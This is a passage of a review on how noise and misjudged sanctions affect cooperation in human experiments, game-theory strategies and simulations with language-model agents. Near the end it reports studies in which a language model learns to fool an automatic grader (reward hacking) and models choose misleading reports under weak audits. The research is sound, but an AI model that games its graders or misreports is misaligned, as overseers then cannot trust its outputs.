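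Noise eventually lowered contributions whether groups had one punisher or many. With perfect records, and with records that were right half the time, contributions, punishment and earnings didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of group. At 75 percent accuracy, groups with many punishers punished more in the first 15 rounds (p = 0.03) and contributed more in the last 15 (p = 0.05) than groups with one, but their earnings weren't significantly different. Fischer and colleagues found the extra early punishment hard to explain. The pattern may not be stable, because they had only eight groups in each version and made 18 such comparisons.

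The single punishers differed more clearly in whom they targeted. They showed no tendency to punish people who seemed to have given more than average, whereas peers did so both when records were perfect and when they were least accurate. Fischer and colleagues suggest that someone who can't contribute has no reason to resent generous members or take revenge on them. Yet removing this kind of punishment didn't raise contributions overall. A single punisher still relied on the same inaccurate records, and if that person was inactive, nobody else in the group could punish.

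The formula applies most directly when a computer fines everyone whose record shows free-riding, which leaves the punisher no discretion. *Judicial error and cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2016) studied an authority that could mistakenly punish contributors or let free-riders off. Both errors reduced cooperation, and they did equal damage, as the formula implies. The study found no sign of the extra harm from punishing contributors (type I errors) that Rizzolli and Stanca thought possible.

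When participants could choose which errors to prevent, they preferred letting free-riders escape to having contributors punished. The working-paper version, *Judicial Error and Cooperation* (2014), reports that this preference was as strong as one would expect from people who wanted to maximize their income, so it need not reflect a sense of justice.

The token game shows why. Suppose 90 percent of players contribute and the sanction is 40 tokens. If punishers mistakenly sanction 10 percent of contributors and catch every free-rider, the average player loses 7.6 tokens to sanctions. If they instead miss 10 percent of free-riders and sanction no contributors, the average loss is 3.6 tokens. The incentive to contribute is 36 tokens in both cases.

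### Which system do people choose?

The experiment in Hangzhou also let groups vote to choose between peer punishment and a central authority. The authority was a computer that took 16 tokens from anyone whose record showed free-riding, and every player paid 3 tokens a round to maintain it. Groups first played four rounds without sanctions, four with peer punishment and four with the authority. They then voted four times, and each decision lasted four rounds.

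| Where records could be wrong | Groups that chose the authority |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 52% |
| Peer punishment only | 92% |
| Authority only | 31% |
| Both | 71% |

Groups avoided whichever system had the worse information. When both had the same error rate, more groups chose the authority than when neither had errors, although this 19-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.33). There is much stronger evidence that groups shifted toward the authority when only peer records were unreliable (p = 0.01).

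Earnings partly explain these votes. In the voting phases, players earned more under peer punishment than under the authority when neither system had errors (36.7 versus 34.7 tokens per round), but less when both did (29.3 versus 30.7). The authority is a computer, so it keeps fining apparent free-riders when scruples make peers hold back.

However, the authority's fines were only just large enough to make contributing pay. With 10 percent errors in both directions, a 16-token fine adds 12.8 tokens to the expected cost of free-riding, only 0.8 more than a player gains by free-riding. Contributions under the authority fell somewhat when its records were noisy, even though contributing still paid on average. Markussen and colleagues suggest that some players struggled to work out which choice was better, and many did learn over time. A slight dislike of risk could also cancel out such a small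 advantage.

When records were noisy, neither system raised earnings above those in the opening rounds, which had no sanctions. That comparison is biased toward the opening rounds, though, because contributions fell quickly and most players were free-riding by the fourth round. Players would probably have earned less per round if the game without sanctions had lasted longer.

After controlling for what groups had earned under each system, noise in peer records still raised the share choosing the authority by 19 percentage points, down from 39 without that control. Markussen and colleagues think that people would rather be fined by mistake by an impersonal system than by someone they play with, and that they dislike having to decide whether to punish when they aren't sure. But past earnings are only a rough guide to what voters expected to earn, so money could explain some of the remaining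 effect. *Judicial error and cooperation* found no such preference beyond income, but its participants chose between types of mistakes by an authority, not between an authority and their peers.

People who can move between systems instead of voting seem to weigh similar factors. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, found that the popularity of a central punisher depended on the combination of how well people could observe contributions and whether the punisher avoided punishing contributors.

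### Missing information instead of wrong information

In the experiments above, inaccurate information makes players punish contributors even in a group where everyone cooperates. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) models missing information instead. Players meet in pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give up *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. Donors who behave well get a good reputation, and players help those who have one.

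When nobody sees what a donor does, the donor keeps their old reputation. This doesn't make cooperation any harder to sustain. If others see only half of all actions, each action is half as likely to affect the donor's reputation, but a reputation lasts twice as long, so the two effects cancel.

Cooperation does become harder if people often can't find out the reputation of the player in front of them, which Kim and Murase call reputation fading. For everyone to keep cooperating, donors have to help strangers whose reputation is unknown. A bad reputation then costs a player help only when the donor recognizes it. If the chance of this is *q*, and observers judge every action correctly, cooperating pays when

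*q* × *b* > *c*

With *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.25, the benefit has to be more than 4. But donors could also punish people they know to have a bad reputation. If punishment takes β from its target, a bad reputation costs *b* + β whenever a donor recognizes it, and the condition becomes

*q* × (*b* + β) > *c*

With *b* = 3, cooperation fails without punishment, because 0.25 × 3 is only 0.75. Adding a punishment of 3 raises this to 1.5, which is enough. Punishing also reduces the donor's payoff, but a donor who refuses to punish can lose their good reputation. This gives donors a reason to punish that selfish players in an ordinary public-goods game don't have.

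Kim and Murase find that punishment under these conditions extends the range in which cooperation can last without lowering average payoffs. When everyone cooperates and errors of judgment are very rare, every reputation is either good or unknown. Donors help in both cases, so they rarely have to punish. In an earlier model they discuss, where reputations could be wrong, people punished more often, and the population often ended up worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

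This is the same difference as between *e*₁ and *e*₂ in the token game. Treating an unknown player as a contributor lets some free-riders go unpunished, which weakens the threat of punishment but does not harm a cooperative group. The groups in the experiments rarely had this option, because they could not tell a false report of free-riding from a true one. The model also assumes that donors and observers always agree on whether a reputation is known. Players in Utrecht lacked this agreement because each saw a separate version of events.

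## What does noise in actions and in imitation do to cooperation?

Even with perfect records, a player may do something they didn't intend, or may copy a neighbor who is earning less. Studies of both kinds of noise often come up in arguments about whether noise helps cooperation, although the players in these studies are not fined.

When the same players meet repeatedly, they can punish each other without fines by refusing to cooperate in the next round. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy that does this, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but in those tournaments players always did what they intended.

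### How one accident echoes

Suppose two tit-for-tat players play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from an experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber. Cooperating costs a player 2 points and gives the partner 8. Both players earn 6 if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 8 and the cooperator loses 2.

Suppose player A means to cooperate in round 3 but defects by accident. In round 4, player B copies that defection, while A copies B's cooperation in round 3. In round 5, A copies B's defection and B goes back to cooperating. They keep taking turns punishing each other because of A's single mistake. Each earns 8 points in one round and loses 2 in the next, an average of 3 instead of 6.

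A second mistake can end this cycle of retaliation or make it worse. If the player whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the other player defects by mistake, both defect until the next mistake.

When each action goes wrong with chance *e*, the chance that a tit-for-tat player cooperates in round *t* is

½ × [1 + (1 − 2*e*)^*t*]

When two tit-for-tat players each have an error rate of 1 percent, the chance that a given player cooperates is 91 percent in round 10, 68 percent in round 50 and 57 percent in round 100. This chance approaches 50 percent for any error rate between zero and one half, though more slowly at lower rates. In the long run, the two players earn no more than if they each chose by coin toss.

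### Strategies that stop the echo

The table shows what happens after the same accident when both players follow one of four strategies. C means cooperate, D means defect, and player A's action comes first.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats | Contrite tit-for-tat | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (accident) | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 4 | C, D | C, C | C, D | D, D |
| 5 | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
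| 6 | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |

Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it ignores a single accident. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the retaliation and keeps cooperating. Pavlov changes its action whenever its last payoff was low. If two Pavlov players are cooperating and player A defects by accident, A gets a high payoff and defects again, while player B gets a low payoff and switches to defecting. Mutual defection then gives both a low payoff, so both switch back to cooperating.

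Another solution is to forgive at random. A generous tit-for-tat player might cooperate 10 percent of the time when strict tit-for-tat would defect. A chain of retaliation set off by one error then lasts for nine retaliations on average, unless another error interrupts it. With an error rate of 1 percent, two such players cooperate about 92 percent of the time in the long run, compared with 50 percent for two strict tit-for-tat players.

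Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar report in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that generous versions of tit-for-tat coped with noise better than the strict version in computer simulations by Axelrod and Dion (1988) and by Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991). Nowak and Sigmund similarly found that tit-for-tat did not eventually win in a population that made random errors, according to Grim (1996) in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*.

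But generosity can invite exploitation. Someone who always defects earns nothing from a strict tit-for-tat player after the first round, but averages 0.8 points a round against one who forgives 10 percent of defections. Against tit-for-two-tats, a player can defect every other round without provoking retaliation, and averages 7 points a round while the other player averages 2. The best response to noise therefore depends on who else is playing. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who hadn't adapted to noise.

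### How people respond to accidents

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer sometimes reversed their choices. After each round, a pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another. Players knew the error rate and saw their partner's actual move, but not the intended one.

| Chance that the computer reversed a choice | Overall cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
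| 1/16 | 82% |
| 1/8 | 59% |

When cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost, the lower error rate did not visibly reduce cooperation, but the higher one reduced it considerably. When cooperating gave the partner only one and a half times the cost and the error rate was 1/8, players cooperated 32 percent of the time.

Players were also slower to retaliate when there were errors. In the games with an error rate of 1/8 where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated 63 to 77 percent of the time immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in comparable games without errors.

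This patience made sense. Suppose half of all partners always mean to cooperate, the other half always mean to defect, and the error rate is 1/8. If a partner cooperates twice and then defects, the odds are seven to one that the defection was an accident. After a second defection in a row, the odds are even, so a player who waits for it has much better grounds for retaliating.

In the experiment by Van Lange and colleagues, people decided how many coins to give a partner whose responses came from a computer program. Sometimes an error made a gift smaller than the giver had intended. These errors reduced cooperation when the program returned the same number of coins it had received, but returning one extra coin each time overcame the effect. If an error makes a gift three coins too small, a partner who returns the same number leaves the shortfall in place, while one who always adds a coin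 makes it up in three responses, provided the other player matches each gift.

### When random payoffs hide what a partner did

A player who sees only their own income may not be able to tell a partner's defection from bad luck. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with 80 people at Purdue University. Two cooperators earned 48 points each, and two defectors earned 25 each. If only one player defected, that player earned 60 and the other earned 13. Each pair had a 90 percent chance of continuing after every round, and each person played ten games with changing partners.

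In the noisy version, the computer added a random number between −24 and 24 to each player's payoff. A cooperator earned between 24 and 72 points if the partner cooperated, and between −11 and 37 if the partner defected. A payoff from 24 to 37 could come from either choice, and payoffs in this range occurred in about 29 percent of rounds. Players also received a rough clue about the partner's payoff, but within this range they still misjudged the partner's choice about a third of the time.

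| | No shocks | Random shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, first three games | 66% | 45% |
| Cooperation, last three games | 68% | 37% |
| Cooperation, all games | 68% | 40% |
| Players who always defected, last three games (estimate) | 4% | 38% |

Evans and Sesmero conclude that the shocks made it harder to threaten retaliation, because players couldn't reliably detect defection. The difference in cooperation is large, but it comes from only seven sessions, three of them with shocks, and players in a session influence each other. Evans and Sesmero also point out that Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette found no significant difference in cooperation in a 2019 experiment where players received a private signal of fixed, known accuracy about their partner's choice.

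Random payoffs can affect cooperation even when players see what their partners did. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth compared fixed payments of a few cents with lotteries for $1 that had the same average value. For example, two players who both cooperated each received 10.5 cents in one condition and a 10.5 percent chance of winning $1 in the other.

When pairs stayed together for ten rounds, the lotteries reduced cooperation. Over 20 such games with different partners, the share of players who cooperated in the first round rose from 61 to 93 percent with fixed payments. With lotteries it rose only from 40 to 48 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. But when players changed partners after every round, the lotteries slowed the decline in cooperation. It fell to about 10 percent within 20 rounds with fixed payments, but took about 180 rounds to do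 so with lotteries.

Bereby-Meyer and Roth explain both results by slower learning. People who meet the same partner repeatedly have to learn that cooperation earns them more, while people who keep meeting strangers learn that it doesn't. After both players cooperated, those who won the lottery cooperated again 83 percent of the time and those who lost did so 68 percent of the time, although the lottery contained no information about the partner. Risk aversion wouldn't explain why the same lotteries reduced cooperation in one setting and increased it in the other.

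Slower learning may have contributed to the result at Purdue, but it can't easily explain why cooperation there fell from 45 to 37 percent as players gained experience. Slower learning could also have affected the result of the experiment by Salahshour and colleagues. If fines vary widely, players may take longer to learn that free-riding is costly, even if they don't mind risk.

None of these experiments tests what happens when people misjudge the chance of punishment but the punishment itself stays the same. When a player defects by accident, the partner actually loses 8 points, and any retaliation is also real. A player who only exaggerates the risk of retaliation cooperates, so the partner has no reason to retaliate.

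A player who underestimates the risk of retaliation may start an echo, but only if the mistake is large enough. Suppose a player considers defecting once against a tit-for-tat partner and then returning to cooperation. The player gains 2 points now but loses 8 in the next round if there is one and the partner retaliates. With a 7/8 chance of another round, the player expects to gain from defecting only if they put the chance of retaliation below 29 percent. As in the token game, errors that don't cross the break-even point have no effect. Even a player who judges the risk perfectly can start an echo by defecting accidentally.

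### How players come to copy a worse strategy

In evolutionary models, noise can also affect how strategies spread. Many of these models, including the institution model of Anagnou and colleagues, use the copying rule from the first section. Modelers call it the Fermi rule, after a formula from physics with the same shape, and often write it with a noise parameter *K*, which equals 1/γ:

Chance that *x* copies *y* = 1 / (1 + e^((*x*'s payoff − *y*'s payoff) / *K*))

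A larger *K* means more noise.

| Noise, *K* | Neighbor earns 0.5 less | Neighbor earns 0.1 less | Neighbor earns 0.5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 27% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 38% | 48% | 62% |
| 10 | 49% | almost 50% | 51% |

When *K* is 1, a player copies someone who earns half a unit less 38 percent of the time.

Imitation noise under the Fermi rule is equivalent to unbiased absolute noise in the comparison of payoffs. Suppose players always copy someone who seems to earn more, but misread the difference in payoffs by a random amount that averages zero. If these errors follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on *K*, players copy with exactly the probability given by the Fermi rule.

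When two strategies earn the same, the chance of copying is 50 percent for any value of the imitation noise *K*. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, imitation noise therefore can't change how many punishers a group needs before contributing earns more than free-riding. In the institution model, by contrast, proportional errors in the perceived cost of free-riding lowered that threshold because they exaggerated the cost on average.

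### Simulations with neighbors

Imitation noise can have more complicated effects when players meet only their neighbors. Guan, Wu and Wang (2007) simulated 10,000 players on a square grid, with no punishment. Each player shared a pot with four neighbors, and contributions were multiplied by a factor *r* before being divided among the five. All players had equal influence in some runs, while in others neighbors were less likely to copy players of a certain type, regardless of those players' earnings. The table shows how the share of cooperators changed as imitation noise (*K*) increased.

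| Influence | Multiplier *r* | All players update at once | Players update one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.8 | rises, then falls | rises, then falls |
| Equal | 5.1 to 6.0 | falls | falls, then rises |
| Unequal | 4.26 | rises, then falls | rises |
| Unequal | 4.8 | rises | rises |
| Unequal | 5.05 | falls, then rises | falls, then rises |

Five players share each pot, so the game is a dilemma only when *r* is below 5. In the rows with *r* above 5, contributing is already profitable, and noise interferes with that choice.

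Noise can have opposite effects on either side of this boundary, as a comparison of two players' payoffs shows. Suppose cooperators occupy one half of the grid and free-riders the other, and one free-rider at the border starts to cooperate. This player has one cooperating neighbor and earns 2*r*/5 − 1. The free-rider behind it, away from the cooperators, earns *r*/5.

| Multiplier *r* | New cooperator earns | Free-rider ahead earns | Chance of copying the free-rider, *K* = 0.01 | Chance of copying the free-rider, *K* = 0.1 |
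|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 98% | 60% |
| 5.1 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 12% | 45% |

More noise helps the new cooperator persist when *r* is 4.8 but hinders it when *r* is 5.1. Many other comparisons happen along the border, so this can't explain every peak and dip in the simulations. The timing of updates also mattered, though Guan and colleagues don't give a mechanism.

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, looked for the lowest multiplier at which any cooperators survived. On a square grid, this threshold was lowest at a moderate level of noise when players interacted in pairs, but with almost no noise when they interacted in groups of five. On a triangular grid, where a player's neighbors are often neighbors of each other, the threshold was lowest with almost no noise for both pairs and larger groups.

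Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the difference to indirect links. Two players who aren't neighbors may still belong to the same group of five, which connects them much as a triangular grid would. They have no such link when the game is played in pairs on a square grid.

This seems to conflict with the 2007 result, in which groups of five on a square grid cooperated most at a moderate level of noise when *r* was 4.8. However, Guan and colleagues counted a player's income only from the group centered on that player, while Szolnoki and colleagues added up income from all five groups to which the player belonged. The 2007 players' payoffs therefore depended only on their immediate neighbors, which may be why the groups behaved more like the pairs in the 2009 study. Guan and colleagues also tracked the share of cooperators at a given multiplier, whereas Szolnoki and colleagues looked for the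 point at which cooperators died out.

These simulations include no sanctions, so neither a peak nor a decline in cooperation is evidence of how misjudging punishment affects it. The institution model of Anagnou and colleagues, in turn, has no neighborhoods. To test whether the two kinds of noise interact, a modeler could put monitors and free-riders on a grid and vary *K* separately from the spread of perceived penalties, while keeping the average perceived penalty correct.

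## How do AI agents respond to sanctions they see imperfectly?

Researchers can also run these games with AI agents as players. Each agent is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which receives the rules and history of the game and replies with a contribution. Experimenters can control exactly what information about punishment each agent receives, which is hard to do with people. But misjudging a sanction can affect an agent's contributions only if the agent responds to sanctions.

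### Do language models respond to punishment?

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of the downloadable model Qwen 2.5 play the token game in groups of four for ten rounds. In some groups, agents could spend up to 10 tokens punishing each of the others, and each token spent took 3 from the target. This option raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it slightly lowered those of the AI agents.

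| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Change | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

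One possible reason, based on the last column, is that punishment was poorly targeted. At three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more received clearly more punishment, so an agent that responded sensibly to the sanctions would have contributed less. Revenge doesn't explain this pattern, because the punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted what it gave in the next. Poor targeting can't be the whole explanation for the fall in contributions, because they also fell at 3 billion parameters, where punishment was unrelated to contributions, and at 32 billion, where low contributors received more punishment.

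Teo gives no margins of error for these changes. The targeting also shifted when the prompt called the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction". The software counted unreadable replies as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

The agents also adjusted very little during a game. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the agents' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model did respond to information in the prompt. When Teo told it what the others would contribute, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, much like people who cooperate if others do. Agents that respond to stated numbers but don't learn from play might react to the chance of punishment only if they are told what it is.

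In each of 15 rounds of the game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Those who chose sanctions could pay 1 token either to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
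| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |

The last three rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation. This fits o1-mini well, since most of its agents free-rode, and one explained that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. The conclusion fits o3-mini less well, because at medium effort its agents always chose sanctions and none of them gave 5 tokens or fewer. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the last row comes from a single run.

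Llama and GPT-4o agents cooperated while using rewards almost exclusively. The threat of punishment may still have influenced them, since a threat can work without being carried out, but their high contributions aren't good evidence that it did.

### Publishing the record of fines

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) tested newer models and varied what the agents could see. They ran 4,320 games with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Five copies of a model played each game for 15 rounds, but in some games a scripted free-rider replaced one copy. Every player received 10 points per round to keep or contribute. One player was the leader throughout and could fine the others, up to a limit on the total. Fining cost the leader nothing, which removed the problem of second-order free-riding.

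In half the games, members saw only their own contributions, fines and earnings. In the other half, they also saw everyone's contributions and the fine the leader had chosen for each member.

Members without this record could still work out the group's total contributions from their own earnings, but they couldn't see what happened to free-riders. A member who always contributed would never find out what free-riding cost, like the law-abiding people in D'Antoni's model. The limit on fines appeared only in the leader's instructions, so members didn't know the largest possible fine either.

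The table covers the games in which the leader could fine members but nobody could make private payments. Earnings are the group's total per round, which would be 50 points if nobody contributed and the leader fined no one.

| Model | What the leader should maximize | Earnings, no record | Earnings, public record | Member contribution, no record | Member contribution, public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
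| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own earnings | 92.5 | 98.4 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own and group earnings | 84.8 | 88.6 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Both, but group first | 97.2 | 98.3 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own earnings | 83.3 | 81.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own and group earnings | 75.1 | 74.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Both, but group first | 65.6 | 70.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Earnings were higher with the public record in four of the six rows, including all three for GPT-5.6 Luna. However, Baltaji and Varshney don't include this comparison among those they list and test, and earnings varied widely from game to game, with standard deviations of 21 to 40 points. Much of that variation arises because the averages combine games with three different returns on contributions, in which a group that contributed everything would earn 75, 125 or 175 points.

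Each average covers 120 games. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, none of the six differences in earnings is larger than about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could easily explain them. But the games with and without the record had the same mix of returns and fine limits, so a matched comparison would be more sensitive than this simple calculation. For example, the paper reports a p-value of 0.0001 for a 7.8-point drop in another comparison, which is only 1.8 standard errors by the simple calculation. The 5.9-point gain in the first row might therefore be statistically significant in a matched comparison.

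Even a clear gain wouldn't show that a more accurate view of the sanctions had helped. The record disclosed contributions and fines together, so members may have copied what others gave. The leader also knew the fines were public and may have chosen different ones as a result, which would have changed the sanctions themselves as well as the members' view of them. Baltaji and Varshney acknowledge the first problem and suggest disclosing different actions separately.

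Withholding all 10 points gained a member 3, 5 or 7 points, depending on the return. In games with private payments but no public record, GPT-5.6 Luna leaders who considered only their own earnings fined free-riders who had offered no payment an average of 7.7 points. The two kinds of leader who also had to consider the group fined them an average of 2.1 and 2.3 points. If fines were similar without private payments, the break-even rule roughly predicts that a public record would encourage contributions under the first kind of leader and discourage them under the other two. Contributions instead rose slightly under all three. The games also don't support Anagnou and colleagues' suggestion that accurate information can keep a group from cooperating, though these groups had a leader from the start and didn't have to create an institution.

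When members could pay the leader privately, GPT-5.6 Luna leaders were more lenient with free-riders who offered payment, even when a public record showed everyone the offers and fines. When a scripted free-rider offered the leader one point every round, average earnings were 3.5 to 15.2 percent lower with the public record than without it, for both models and all three kinds of leader.

### Agents that estimate their own risk

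In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) built agents that estimate how likely a fine is before they act. Baltaji and Varshney didn't ask members for this estimate. The PAVE agents live in a simulated town with traffic rules. Before an agent decides whether to break a rule, a language model scores the situation from 1 to 100 on the risk of detection, the behavior of others, what others would approve of, the benefit, and whether breaking the rule is justified. If the justification score is below the agent's personal threshold, the agent has to comply.

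In one scenario, a café caught fire and officers told people at some intersections to hold back. Agents running on GPT-4o broke the rules at 5 percent of opportunities within three tiles of an officer and at 65 percent beyond twelve tiles. This difference could reflect deterrence, or the agents may simply have been following instructions. Agents who complied at supervised intersections mentioned the officer in 88 percent of their explanations.

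A scenario with a silent officer is more informative. Agents without the scoring system followed jaywalkers across the street 58 percent of the time on a day with no officer and 42 percent the next day, when an officer stood nearby. Agents with the scoring system rarely jaywalked on either day (4 and 2 percent), because being late for a meeting didn't count as a good enough reason.

Yehia and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes the agents' perceived chance of detection fall with distance from an officer, rather than having them learn the risk from experience. They didn't compare the resulting risk scores with any real chance of punishment. Thirty human raters found the scores fairly plausible, at 5.14 out of 7, but this was the lowest rating for any of the eight parts they judged, and a plausible score can still be far from the true risk.

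*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) describes an earlier design that does learn from experience, through reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The agents move around a simulated landscape where they can replant berries in different colors or clean up pollution, and they can "zap" one another as punishment. Each agent uses the group's public sanctions to train a classifier, a program that predicts which situations will draw disapproval. Agents do better if they avoid provoking disapproval, and they receive an extra internal reward for punishing when the classifier predicts that others would.

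That extra reward could make a mistaken belief come true. If several agents wrongly conclude that the group punishes a certain act, they will start punishing it. A false belief couldn't create an institution from nothing in the simulations by Anagnou and colleagues, but it might among these learners. The same process could lead a group to punish something harmless. Because the agents all learn from the same public sanctions, they may well share a bias.

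### Changing the chance of punishment

A few recent studies vary the real chance of punishment for AI agents or what the agents are told about it, though none uses a public-goods game. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model from xAI. The agents could punch, intimidate or rob one another, or set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction.

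In one version, agents read in the prompt that a reported crime "may be proven", and the chance of proof came from Australian crime statistics, such as 49 percent for intimidation. In another, they read that a reported crime is "always proven", which was true because the system kept a signed record of every action. One agent, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to create conflict, and it committed most of the crimes. Each row of the table is the total of five runs.

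| Where agents could report | What the prompt said about reports | All crimes | Sanctions per 100 crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police station only | no enforcement | 191 | 0 | 39 |
| Police station only | "may be proven" | 267 | 6 | 18 |
| Police station only | "always proven" | 260 | 4 | 9 |
| Anywhere | "may be proven" | 154 | 14 | 28 |
| Anywhere | "always proven" | 118 | 31 | 11 |

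The runs in the last two rows were shorter, so their totals aren't comparable with those above. When agents could report from anywhere, crime was lower when proof was certain in four of the five pairs of runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the reduction to the other agents, not Anchor. But by their own figures, Anchor's crimes fell from 126 to 107, slightly more than half of the total drop. The other agents' crimes did fall by a much larger percentage. Sanctions had little visible effect on Anchor, which typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time.

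In the police-station rows, agents rarely walked to the station, so crimes led to sanctions slightly less often in the "always proven" version than in the "may be proven" version. Yet agents other than Anchor committed half as many crimes in the "always proven" version. If this isn't chance, they were responding to the prompt's wording rather than the real risk of sanctions. The "always proven" statement was true but easy to misread, because it covered only reported crimes.

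Exaggerated fear of sanctions may have helped in the last row too. Intimidation gained an agent 80 units of influence and a sanction took away 210, so intimidation increased influence on average if the chance of a sanction was below 38 percent. The real chance was about 31 percent, so an agent that knew this and cared only about influence would have kept offending.

These are small numbers from one model, without significance tests, and the researchers designed the record-keeping system they were testing. They point out that certain proof and the promise of certain proof always came together, so they can't separate the two effects. They suggest combining certain proof with the vaguer prompt, or uncertain proof with the confident prompt, though the second would mean lying to the agents.

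How a sanction is described can also affect how agents respond. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models chose between honest and misleading reports under different audit rules. The models nearly always chose the report with the highest expected payoff when the prompt listed those payoffs, but they chose the honest report much less often when it only described the audit rule. In the token game, an agent told that "free-riding costs 15 tokens on average" might therefore contribute, while one told that a coin toss decides whether free-riders are fined 30 tokens might not.

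The size of the sanction may matter too. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, *Law in Silico* (2025) simulated a society with lawmakers and courts and found that agents committed fewer crimes when they perceived punishment as more severe.

An AI system can also learn about punishment during training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to earn high scores from an automatic grader that it could learn to fool. They audited scores at random, replacing the grader's score with a more reliable one and fining the model if the grader's score had been too high. As in Becker's argument, rarer audits came with larger fines, so the chance of an audit multiplied by the fine rate stayed the same. Other language models then judged whether the trained model's answers were better than its answers before training.

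| Chance of an audit | Fine per unit of excess score | Answers judged better than before |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare, heavy fines barely improved the answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in training, because a few heavily fined answers dominated each update. People who estimate a risk from a handful of rounds face a similar problem. But frequent audits also gave the model more reliable scores to learn from. With 5 percent audits and no fines, the figure was 68.0 percent, so better scores alone could explain about a third of the improvement at that audit rate. There was no such comparison for 20 percent audits.

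A test of perception noise must give agents different estimates of the same risk while keeping the average estimate correct, and none of these studies does this. The experiment proposed earlier for people, in which each player sees what happened to five past free-riders, would also work with AI agents. Some agents facing a true 0.20 chance of being sanctioned, and some facing a 0.40 chance, would happen to see two of the five free-riders sanctioned. Comparing these agents' first-round choices would show whether the true chance matters when the evidence is the same.

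Each agent would need its own sample of cases, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. Teo found that a single model's choices clustered around one value, and that making its replies more random only spread them around that value. Mixing models of different sizes and settings raised the relative spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the 0.200 found in people. If identical agents all read the same five cases, they would probably make the same mistake, and the experiment would measure the effect of bias instead of noise.
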